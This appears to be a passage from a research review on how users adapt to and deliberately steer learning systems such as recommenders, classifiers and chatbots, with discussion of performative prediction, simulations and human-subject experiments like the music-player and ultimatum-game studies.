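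### Who adjusts faster

Retraining and user adjustment rarely take the same amount of time. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the slower side becomes the leader, which in game theory is the side that moves first and takes the other's reaction into account. The faster side has time to react fully to each move, so the slower side does best to choose its moves with that reaction in mind.

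Zrnic and colleagues use a spam filter as their running example. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it, so the developer leads. If the developer retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, getting past today's filter gains them little, and they do better to write emails that will make the retrained filter lenient. Zrnic and colleagues also cite Uber drivers who logged off together to create an apparent shortage, then came back once the pricing algorithm had raised fares.

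Users can lead in this way without calculating the developer's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues assume only that, over many rounds, users do about as well on average as if they had made the best single choice every time. People could do this by trying different habits and keeping those that still work after the system has reacted.

Letting users lead can be better for both the users and the developer. In one of the paper's examples, a developer predicts quality from a measure that users can inflate to raise their predicted score. Suppose each honest unit of the measure corresponds to one unit of quality, and users can inflate the measure by up to 3 units.

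| | Developer leads | Users lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation by users | 3 | 1 |
| Weight the developer puts on the measure | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gain in users' predicted score | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Developer's loss, apart from random noise | 0.45 | 0.25 |

When the developer leads, it expects users to inflate the measure as much as they can, so it gives the measure little weight. When users lead, they know that heavy inflation will make the developer discount the measure. If they inflate by *m*, the weight becomes 1/(1 + *m*²) and their gain is *m*/(1 + *m*²), which is highest when *m* is 1. They therefore limit their inflation to that level, and the measure stays useful.

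This depends on users acting as a group. An individual whose data hardly affect the model gains from inflating as much as possible, whatever everyone else does. A user can lead alone only if the system learns mainly from her own behaviour. The formula in the example also lacks an adjustable constant. With one, the developer could subtract the inflation, because everyone inflates by the same amount.

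Suppose users change their habits about once a month. If the developer retrains daily, the model adapts to them long before their next change, so users lead and can benefit from steering it. If the developer retrains yearly, users have months to learn the current model's habits and can exploit them until the next version. The developer could then lead, but it doesn't if it simply fits each new model to last year's data. Perdomo and colleagues analyse this ordinary retraining, which moves towards a stable model. To lead, the developer has to choose a model based on how users will behave after they have adjusted to it. Zrnic and colleagues' method is to deploy slightly altered models, wait for users to adjust, and move towards the versions that do better. In their simulations the slower side moved 50,000 times, which is far too many for a developer that retrains once a year.

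The forum example also shows that frequent retraining is safer with some reader reactions and more dangerous with others. Suppose that each day the average score moves a tenth of the way towards the level that the displayed prediction would eventually produce. If readers push back at 1.2 points for each predicted point, yearly retraining gives the widening swings in the earlier table, because readers have fully reacted before the forum corrects its prediction. Daily retraining takes the prediction smoothly from 10 to about 4.5. But if readers pile on at the same rate, daily retraining pushes the average past 22 within ten days, whereas under yearly retraining it would stay below 22 until the next retraining. A developer therefore has to find out how its users react before choosing how often to retrain.

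Zrnic and colleagues assume that users' pace is fixed. If users could also choose their pace, and both sides wanted to lead, each might wait for the other and neither would move. The conclusions about who benefits come only from simple regression models. The advantage disappeared in some simulations, such as when users could change their data only a little.

### Simulated recommenders

The results so far describe the data as a whole. To follow individual users through a feedback loop, researchers simulate them, which requires a rule for how each user reacts.

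Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and every user picked one item. Users weighed how much they expected to enjoy each item against its position in their recommendation list. To choose the tenth item over the first, a user had to expect more than six times as much enjoyment from it. The paper compared six recommenders: one that ranked items at random, an ideal one with full information about every user's tastes, and four that relied on popularity, item descriptions, friends' choices or patterns in past choices.

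In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. Similar users' choices then overlapped more than they would have under the ideal recommender, but the excess soon faded. In the other version, the recommenders retrained every round from the eleventh onwards. The excess overlap kept growing for every recommender except the random one, without increasing users' enjoyment of their choices. Users who lost the most enjoyment, compared with ideal recommendations, generally also had the most excess overlap. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 rounds in one place, but its training schedules add up to 100. The reconstruction of the experiment in *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit, also used 100 rounds.

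Users in this simulation do not adapt. Their choices become less informative because the recommender determines what they notice and then treats their choices as evidence of taste. This feedback loop also distorts comparisons between algorithms, since data collected under one recommender favour others that resemble it. In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021), Jadidinejad and co-authors report evidence of this from outside simulation. Using a dataset with randomly chosen items, they found a strong correlation between the recommender that had collected the feedback and new models trained or tested on it. Chaney and colleagues had some early success with weighting choices differently to offset the recommender's influence, but left a full study to later work.

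Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change instead. Their simulated user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it, when it appears, with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). For a typical self-reinforcing item, a click raises her interest by about 0.005 and a missed click lowers it by the same amount. If she starts at 0.5, she clicks 62% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.0012 per showing on average. At 2, she clicks 88% of the time and it rises by about 0.0038. If she starts at −0.5, it falls just as it rose at 0.5. A small initial leaning therefore tends to grow, and the growth speeds up. (For some items the effect has the opposite sign, so that a click dulls her interest.)

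In one experiment, five recommenders each chose 5 items out of 100 at every step for 5,000 steps. All but the random one soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that had information about which interests would move most quickly, followed by one that always had exact information about the user's current interests. Drift was slower under two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random recommendation. More accurate predictions thus pushed tastes to extremes sooner. Adding a little random error to the recommender with exact information sped up the drift, because the error led by chance to items whose appeal grew quickly, but a lot of error slowed it down.

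Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, ideally at a steady rate. With a steady supply of new items, both learning algorithms stopped driving interests to extremes, but the two recommenders with perfect information still did. These results depend on the assumption that exposure reinforces interest without limit. A listener may get bored of a song she has heard fifty times, and then the loop corrects itself.

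The user in this simulation doesn't know how the recommender works, and her clicks reflect her taste at the time. An old click is a poor guide because her taste has since changed. To the platform, though, her record could look much like that of a user in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, whose tastes are fixed, or that of a viewer who skips comedies to keep them out of her feed. In each case, clicks concentrate on fewer kinds of item. More varied recommendations would reveal neglected tastes in the user with fixed tastes, but might create new ones in the user whose tastes respond to exposure. The viewer who skips comedies might skip the extra items too, to get her old feed back.

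### Loops with memory

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use the mathematics with which engineers design thermostats and autopilots. They give the recommender, the users and the creators of content each a hidden state *x* and a visible output *y*. For a user at time *t*, who receives the recommendations *y*ʳ,

next state: *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *y*ʳₜ)

visible behaviour: *y*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ, *y*ʳₜ).

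The state can include opinions and tastes, and the output might be a purchase or the time spent on a video. Unlike the basic form of *D*(θ), this description accounts for past recommendations, so two users who receive the same recommendations today may react differently because of what they saw last month. In principle, the state could also include what a user has learned about the algorithm, so the same equations could describe a user who tries to steer it.

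De Pasquale and colleagues focus on feedback loops that amplify an initial disadvantage. If a recommender models one group of users poorly, those users receive less relevant items and engage less, which leaves the recommender with less data about them. Creators face a similar loop, because early engagement brings a post more exposure, which brings more engagement. This gives some creators a reason to game the system by buying fake clicks from bots.

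Because users look mostly at the top of a list, a tiny difference in predicted scores can produce a large difference in the attention creators receive. More accurate prediction would not solve this problem. De Pasquale and colleagues propose that platforms pursue fairness over time alongside engagement, instead of enforcing it in every recommendation. This may reduce engagement at first, but they argue that it can benefit the platform later if fewer users and creators leave. Their argument depends on knowing how the hidden states evolve, but a platform observes only the outputs.

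### What a developer can measure

A developer can calculate γ and β for a simple model because they depend on a loss the developer chose. Large neural networks generally don't have the single bowl-shaped loss that the theorem requires, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* cites work that extends the convergence result to some of them.

Measuring sensitivity requires an experiment. The forum could display a prediction of 10 beside some randomly chosen posts and 14 beside others. If the two groups average 15 and 17 points, each additional predicted point raises the average score by half a point. This estimate is only a lower limit on ε, which has to cover every pair of models and every feature of the data. A short experiment also misses slow changes in habits, and readers who see both kinds of post may compare them, which could distort the result.

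Zrnic and colleagues suggest that a company can judge whether it or its users adapt faster by using how fast its data drift as a rough measure of users' speed. But data also drift with the news, the seasons and the arrival of new users. Following the same accounts over time would exclude new users. Randomly leaving some accounts on an unchanged model would help separate reactions to a new model from the effects of outside events.

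Even a perfect estimate of ε would not show what causes the response. The higher-rated posts may gain votes because readers trust the prediction, because they enjoy joining a crowd, or because their friends hope to push the posts higher still. The logs don't record users' beliefs about the algorithm or their enjoyment. Jiang and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their work, since testing it on real people would require a good proxy for interest. In the music service whose listeners pressed "like" 165 times both before and after they adapted, an experiment that counted likes would have estimated the sensitivity as zero.

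## Laboratory experiments on people who know they are training a system

In a laboratory, researchers can influence what people believe about an algorithm by describing the same software to them in different ways. If they assign the descriptions at random, a change in the system or in the mix of users can't explain a difference in behaviour between groups, and any initial bias in the feedback affects every group alike.

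### A music player with random songs

Cen and colleagues ran such an experiment to test whether listeners fit their model of a strategic user. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs, and recruited 750 people through an online service for paid studies. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme, which left 657 for analysis. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196 popular songs in 16 genres, so participants' actions did not affect which songs it picked next.

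Before the first session, half of the participants read that the researchers were testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the aim was to learn what music people in general like. The first session was a warm-up, in which the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second session, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three messages. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes than it had in the warm-up, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The third group got the warm-up instructions again, with no information about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues mention in an earlier draft that the participants who expected recommendations received three at the end.

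The message about likes had a large effect. Participants who read it liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 among those who read about listening time. The ratio of these averages is 1.83. The paper's regression implies 1.88, and its abstract reports 1.9.

| Second session | Message about likes, compared with no information | Message about listening time, compared with no information | Promise of recommendations, compared with no promise |
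|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within 5 seconds | no clear difference | no clear difference | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks, such as pausing or jumping ahead | no clear difference | no clear difference | 6.9 more |
| Average listening time per song | no clear difference | no clear difference | about a fifth shorter |
| Spread of listening times | about a sixth narrower (p = 0.06) | about a sixth wider (p = 0.06) | about a quarter narrower |

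Cen and colleagues expected people who thought listening time mattered to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner. This would widen the spread of listening times without necessarily changing the average. The results are in that direction but fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A weaker effect on listening time would make sense, because distorting it takes a listener more effort than pressing a button.

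The messages also affected whether people used the rating buttons. The share of participants who rated at most one song was 15% with no information, 4% after the message about likes and 23% after the message about listening time. The promise of recommendations barely changed this share, but it raised the share who rated more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%.

Much of that increase came from faster skipping. People with the promise got through more songs in their five minutes, so they had more to rate. They did not rate significantly more often per song heard than people without the promise, whereas the effects of the two messages remained clear on that measure. Cen and colleagues interpret the fast skipping as an attempt to train the algorithm, since a listener who only wanted to enjoy the session would have stayed with the songs she liked. If they are right, an early skip from a listener who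 is training the algorithm is weaker evidence of dislike than usual, because she may have moved on once she had heard enough to give a rating.

The promise also had a larger effect on people who often used music services, who have more to gain from good recommendations. It added 4.7 ratings among frequent users and 1.5 among the rest.

### Did participants just try to please the researchers?

A participant who reads that an algorithm uses likes may press the like button because she thinks the researchers want her to. Psychologists call this experimenter demand. Cen and colleagues argue that it can't be the main explanation for their results, but some of their arguments are weaker than they appear.

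Cen and colleagues point out that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose and could hardly guess what the other group had read. But a participant who reads that researchers are testing an algorithm that will try to learn her taste can still guess that they would welcome plenty of feedback. The promise also increased pausing and jumping ahead, which is more telling because the instructions never mentioned either. In the earlier draft, this measure also counted likes and dislikes, and both the promise and the messages had strong effects on it. When Cen and colleagues removed the likes and dislikes, the effects of the messages were no longer significant. The effect of the promise remained, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.04 instead of p < 0.001).

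Cen and colleagues also note that people who read about listening time used the rating buttons less, although the message they read didn't mention the buttons. But people who wanted to please the researchers would also have shifted their attention from the buttons to how long they listened. Cen and colleagues add that people who read about likes significantly changed how much their listening times varied, but they report a p-value of 0.06.

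Cen and colleagues' last argument is that younger and older participants responded to the promise in different ways, which they consider unlikely under experimenter demand. Participants under 35 increased their fast skips more than older ones (by 5.6 compared with 1.3). But Cen and colleagues also say that younger people used fewer likes and older people more, while their table shows that ratings increased in both groups, with no significant difference between them. They had planned to look at people under 25 but found only 72, so they moved the cut-off to 35. Younger and older people might also try to please researchers in different ways.

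The design allows a more direct test of whether people adjusted their ratings to get better recommendations. If they did, the messages should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no such difference. They suggest that participants assumed from experience that likes are the best way to influence a recommender, whatever message they got. The test is also imprecise. The message about likes raised the number of ratings by a factor of about 1.4, and among people promised recommendations, the data are compatible with a factor up to a third smaller or larger. Still, many people who expected no recommendations changed their ratings to suit the algorithm, perhaps from habit or to help the researchers. The experiment can't separate these motives.

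Some participants were certainly trying to steer the system. In the questionnaire afterwards, two said they had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they didn't like because they hoped to get more rock or punk. About half of the participants (53%) said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions, but the messages had similar effects on those who did not report a change, so some may have adapted without noticing.

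People heard the same random mix of songs, but those who read that the algorithm gave more weight to likes left nearly twice as many ratings as those who read that it gave more weight to listening time. Whatever the participants' motive, the result suggests that rewriting a help page could change a platform's data even if the algorithm stays the same. Cen and colleagues also warn that a new algorithm may attract more likes because users are trying to correct it, and a company that counts likes would mistake this for approval.

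The experiment does not show whether the ratings became less honest, because Cen and colleagues did not measure which songs people enjoyed. An extra like may be false, as with Blink-182, or it may be an honest like from someone who doesn't usually rate songs. Even if the extra likes are honest, the platform should interpret the data differently, because a missing rating is more informative when a listener rates nearly every song than when they rarely rate any.

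### Giving up money to train a fairer AI

People give up nothing when they press "like", so likes reveal little about how much they would give up to influence a system. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game to put a price on that influence. One player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects the offer. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if she rejects. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum.

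In the first experiment, participants played 24 rounds as the responder. In each round, they received between $1 and $6 out of $10 from another person or an AI. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session. A picture of a webcam and a caption reminded them of this in every round. The 103 people in the control group heard nothing about training.

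The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues defined as $1 to $3. The groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6. The paper reports no standardised effect size, but with these group sizes, its test statistic for unfair offers (t = 2.62) corresponds to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations in how often people accepted. Psychologists would usually call this small to medium.

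These participants may have acted only for their own later gain, since they expected to face the AI again in a follow-up session that would pay three times as much. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a third group, whose members read that only other people would face the AI they trained.

| Group in the second experiment | Participants | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers, compared with controls |
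|---|---|---|
| Trained an AI they would meet | 127 | 0.62 standard deviations |
| Trained an AI only others would meet | 107 | 0.69 standard deviations |
| Control | 101 | – |

The effect sizes in the table are again converted from the paper's test statistics. Both training groups rejected clearly more unfair offers than the control group. The two training groups did not differ significantly from each other, although the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. Both also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4. An AI that learned from their choices would overestimate how much money people insist on when they are not training a system.

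The people who trained an AI for others came close to poisoning as defined earlier, because they gave feedback that differed from their ordinary choices in order to change how a system treats strangers. But they meant well, and many developers would welcome the result. A filter designed to catch only hostile feedback would miss their feedback.

An individual chatbot user gains little by exaggerating a rating. Treiman and colleagues' results suggest that people may misreport anyway if they care how the system treats others. But the participants may have thought their 24 choices would change the AI considerably, and a chatbot user may not expect that from one thumbs-down.

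Participants gave up little money by rejecting an offer, because they received only 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues mention earlier research in which people accepted unfair offers more often when the stakes were higher, and they don't know whether people would still train the AI at such stakes.

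The webcam picture makes the motive harder to identify. Only the training groups saw it, and people who feel watched may take a firmer stand on fairness even if they don't want to teach anyone. A control group watched by an AI that did not learn from them would help separate the two effects. Treiman and colleagues also did not specify how the AI would learn. They suggest that participants might reject more offers if they thought it would maximise its own earnings than if they thought it would copy their idea of fairness. Another explanation they consider is that people train a fair AI for strangers in the hope that strangers will do the same for them. Treiman says in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news item from the researchers' university, WashU, that she is running further experiments on people's motives and strategies.

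*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the same game, in which people again changed their choices to train the AI. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. People who had trained an AI before kept to their new behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that this behaviour had become a habit. Some participants may instead have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or come to think of low offers as unacceptable.

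On any of these explanations, people may not go back to their old behaviour when the reason for changing it disappears. Users who have switched off the use of their data for training may therefore not give a company a baseline free of steering. Even if they no longer have a reason to steer the system, those who have spent months doing so may carry on.

### Behaviour under AI assessment

People also change their behaviour when an AI judges them without learning from them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs or college places. The participants wanted a favourable decision and had no interest in what the assessor might learn, so they resemble the loan applicants of strategic classification more than the Spotify listener. The studies are useful here because they test the role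 of beliefs more directly.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those with the AI assessor described their approach as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations) and less intuitive. Nobody had told them what the assessor valued, but they assumed that an AI would put much more weight on analytical qualities than a person would.

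Another study included a group who described themselves with no mention of assessment. Their average score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people with a human assessor and 5.85 for people with an AI assessor. So people adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more for the AI. If an employer hired only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants who faced both kinds of assessor would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them might have scored above 6 once and below it once even with the same assessor both times, since people rarely give exactly the same answers twice.

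Goergen and colleagues then added an incentive by making participants' performance determine whether they could join a paid research pool. Participants ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. As before, those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical qualities higher. The effect was about half as large as in the college study (r = 0.11, or roughly 0.22 standard deviations), although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

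Changing people's beliefs about the algorithm removed the effect. Participants who first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong ranked the qualities much as people with a human assessor did. Those who had to write down why an algorithm might focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor. This is good evidence that beliefs drive the behaviour, though experimenter demand is a concern here too, because the second task made it fairly plain what participants were supposed to think.

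Goergen and colleagues also looked for the effect among real applicants. They posted two versions of the same job on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and said in one that an AI would assess the applications. Among the 278 applicants in the final sample, those told about the AI rated themselves slightly more analytical than the others did (4.41 compared with 4.02). But freelancers chose whether to apply, so the AI version may have attracted more analytical people rather than caused applicants to adapt. Random assignment largely rules out this explanation in the other studies.

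Laws such as the EU's AI Act require people to be told when an AI assesses them. Goergen and colleagues point out that this disclosure may change how applicants behave, and suggest correcting people's beliefs about what the AI scores highly. Not telling people would not restore honest answers either. In a survey of 1,421 applicants to companies that used game-based tests, most suspected that an algorithm was involved although nobody had told them. Those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more.

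### What short, paid tasks can show

In all three groups of studies, researchers changed what people believed about a system, and people behaved differently even though the system stayed the same. This is strong evidence against the assumption that a person's reaction depends only on the item in front of her, but much weaker evidence about how often people steer the services they use every day.

One reason is that the researchers supplied the beliefs. A participant in the music experiment read one clear sentence about what the algorithm paid attention to, minutes before she used it. A listener at home has to work this out from experience, and may get it wrong or never think about it. The results show how people respond to a belief once they have it, but not how many people hold one. Cen and colleagues do find that participants given no information about the algorithm rated more songs than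 those who read about listening time, which suggests that the uninformed group already assumed music services use ratings. If that group was steering the algorithm out of habit, the experiment underestimates total steering, because it used that group as the baseline.

The participants were also unusual. People who take paid studies are used to reading instructions carefully, and Cen and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks. Someone half-listening to a playlist while cooking is more like the excluded participants than those in the analysis. But she has more at stake than three recommendations or a fraction of a cent, because her habits may affect what she hears for months. It is unclear which difference matters more.

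Average differences don't show how many people changed their behaviour. An average difference of three likes could mean that everyone pressed the button a little more or that a few people pressed it far more. If some participants reacted in opposite ways, their changes would partly cancel out and the average would understate how much people adapt.

Finally, the music player never responded to what listeners did during the sessions. A participant who marked a song she hated as liked in order to hear more punk got another random song, and five minutes was too short for her to conclude that her likes had no effect. On a real service, she would eventually find out whether this worked, and could then keep doing it, try something else or give up.

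## Experiments in which people and machines learn from each other over time

When a system responds to its users, they can compare what it does now with what it did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this comparison can lead people to punish an action they would otherwise have praised. They paid people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Each participant read that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples. The bad dog walked straight across the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

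After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for rewards such as treats and punishments such as scolding. Each dog followed a script and did not learn from the feedback. It made two runs in its usual way and took the detour on the third, so the first step of the third run was the same for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two runs | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
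|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish the step otherwise. A system that treated each rating as a fixed judgement of the step would draw opposite conclusions from different trainers' ratings.

### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues interpret such feedback as an *advantage*, the value of an action minus what the learner usually achieves:

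A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, including its later consequences, and V(s) is the value the learner can expect from that situation if it behaves as usual. Subtracting V from Q gives an action worth 5 a score of +2 when the usual result is 3 and −2 when the usual result is 7.

The formula also predicts that praise fades as a learner improves. Suppose a dog can choose between an action worth 5 and one worth 1. If it picks the better action half the time, its average result is 3, and the better action gets feedback of +2. If it picks the better action 90% of the time, its average result is 4.6, and the feedback for that action drops to +0.4. Once it always picks the better action, the feedback is 0.

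The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. The alright dog behaved the same way on its third run as on its first two, so its advantage was zero, but it received the most negative average feedback of the three dogs. Participants may have compared it with the shortest route as well as with its own past, or lost patience because it had ignored two rounds of scolding. The formula also predicts harsher feedback for the good dog than for the alright one, but the experiment found no significant difference.

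MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, around this interpretation. After each action, it changes the parameters θ of the learner's policy by

change in θ = α × *f* × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

Here *f* is the trainer's feedback, α sets the step size, and π(s,a) is the probability that the learner picks the action. The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s,a) keeps common actions from getting extra weight just because the learner tries them more often. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves its probability unchanged. If praise for a good action shrinks from 2 to 0.4, COACH still makes the action more likely, but more slowly.

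An older method called TAMER treats feedback as a sample of an action's fixed score, so it can unlearn a correct action when the trainer praises it less over time. In one demonstration, the trainer taught a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward, and it drove forward. Because one reward was less than the robot had received before, TAMER lowered the score for staying still below the score for driving forward.

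COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried to teach the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER failed on the ones the trainer had to build up from simpler parts. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, so these trials don't show how well COACH works with ordinary users.

Earlier studies had already found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. The advantage formula can explain this, but so can fatigue. Developers need to know which it is, because a tired trainer's silence isn't a sign of approval. Fatigue can't easily explain the dog experiment, where people had to respond to every step. A tired participant would have left the slider near the middle instead of moving it to opposite sides depending on the dog's past. Longer experiments could separate the two explanations by deliberately making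 the learner relapse. Trainers should start correcting it again if they had gone quiet because they were satisfied rather than tired.

For chatbots, the advantage formula suggests that comparisons between answers should be less affected by a user's changing expectations than single ratings are. Suppose two answers are worth 5 and 4 to a user. If she is used to answers worth 3, she rates them +2 and +1, and if she is used to answers worth 7, she rates them −2 and −3. Both ratings go from positive to negative, but the difference between them is still one point, and the usual reward-model formula depends only on that difference. Comparisons can still change if experience with the chatbot also changes which qualities she cares about.

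### Giving the old model to practised users

Between last year's results and this month's, the model has usually changed and its users have usually become more practised. A *crossed design* separates the effects of these two changes by testing both the old and the new model with both new and practised users.

| | New users | Practised users |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
| New model | C | D |

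An ordinary before-and-after comparison measures D − A, the combined gain from practice and the new model. B − A is the gain from practice with the old model, and C − A is the gain from the new model without practice. If these two gains don't add up to D − A, the effect of practice depends on the model. For example, users may have learned to do things that only the new model can handle.

Three studies of continually retrained systems collected data for every cell except C. In each, paid online workers played a cooperative game with a model, the researchers retrained it on the results, and people then played with the new version. At the end, the researchers randomly assigned games to either the first model or the latest one. They then compared the first model's results in these games with its results at the start.

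In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), the system wrote instructions for collecting cards in a 3D world and people carried them out. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) swapped the roles. People wrote the instructions and pressed buttons to praise or criticise the software as it moved. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described abstract shapes for a model to select, and the system inferred feedback from remarks such as "great" or "try again".

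| Success rate | First model, at the start | First model, at the end | Latest model, at the end | Share of the total gain without a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues (14 rounds) | 44.8% | 45.1% | 79.4% | 1% |
| Suhr and Artzi (11 rounds) | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% | 22% |
| Chen and colleagues (6 rounds) | 31% | 33% | 82% | 4% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the models. The users' share was largest in Suhr and Artzi's game, perhaps because players there could choose what to ask for. People in the shape game could choose their words but not their targets, and those in Kojima and colleagues' game could only follow instructions. Over time, instructions that involved several cards at once fell from 6.5% to 3.7% of all instructions in Suhr and Artzi's game, while those that involved exactly one rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. Software that gets easier requests will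 look more accurate even if it hasn't improved. The 22% estimate is rough, though, because it rests on ratings of only 400 instructions, and chance could account for much of the 3.7-point rise.

The comparison also assumes that the workers at the end resembled those at the start. If less able workers had dropped out, the old model would have done better even if no one had learned anything. The practised users had also worked mostly with later models, so some of their habits may have suited the old model badly. In that case, B − A understates what they had learned.

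People can change their behavior even when the effect on success is small. In the shape game, their descriptions became shorter and used fewer different words over the first three rounds. They also said "try again" less often, but Chen and colleagues think this happened at least partly because the model made fewer mistakes.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their system could still interpret the remarks. They asked other workers to judge from each conversation whether the speaker had been satisfied, and compared these judgements with the system's. In every round, the workers judged that speakers had reacted positively or neutrally to more than 90% of the actions that the system counted as successes. This is good evidence that the change in language didn't confuse the system. But the workers relied on the same remarks, so if speakers had stopped complaining about mistakes, both the workers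 and the system would have missed it.

In Kojima and colleagues' game, the system wrote instructions for people to follow and learned mainly from whether they completed the task. This signal may have become misleading because people were helpful. Kojima and colleagues suggest that followers may have made up for missing details by exploring, in which case the system recorded a vague instruction as a success. The instructions did become shorter and dropped some useful landmarks. In a sample of 100 instructions that had gone wrong, 8 were too vague in the first round and 26 in the last. Because failures became much rarer overall, this is a rise from about 5.5% to 7% of all instructions. These figures leave out any vague instructions that people still managed to follow.

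Over the rounds, the share of the software's moves after which Suhr and Artzi's players pressed the praise button rose from 45% to 60%. The advantage formula predicts that this understates the improvement, because people who are used to better software should be harder to please. Redeploying the old software made it possible to test this directly, by checking whether practised users praised it less than new users had for equally good moves. Suhr and Artzi instead used the redeployment to compare accuracy and game scores.

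### Rewriting prompts for a better image model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, filled all four cells by running prompts written for one model on the other, instead of switching people between models. Their 1,893 participants had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly gave each participant either DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which, and offered an $8 bonus to the top fifth. A separate program scored how closely each image resembled the target.

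People with DALL-E 3 came 0.0164 closer to the target on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap in length grew with each attempt. Several weeks later, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts from both groups through both models. The table compares the average similarity for each combination with that of DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2.

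| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (no clear difference) | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced a gain of 0.0084, 51% of the total. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to people adapting their prompts. But the split depends on the order of the two changes. If the new prompts come first, they add only 0.0020 (12%), and the new model then adds the other 88%. A more neutral description is that the new model alone gives about half of the gain, better prompts alone give at most 12%, and the remaining 37% requires both. The longer descriptions helped because DALL-E 3 could act on the extra detail.

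The same dependence may explain why practice added so little in the three games. Bringing back the old model shows how much users' new habits help with that model, but habits formed with a better model may help more when people use the better one.

Some of the new habits would also distort the feedback a system reads from conversations. People using DALL-E 3 were more likely than those using DALL-E 2 to refine their previous prompt instead of starting afresh. If the system counted reworded requests as negative feedback, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues do, DALL-E 3 might well have received more of it despite being the better model. The experiment exaggerates this problem because everybody had to submit ten prompts, even if they were already satisfied.

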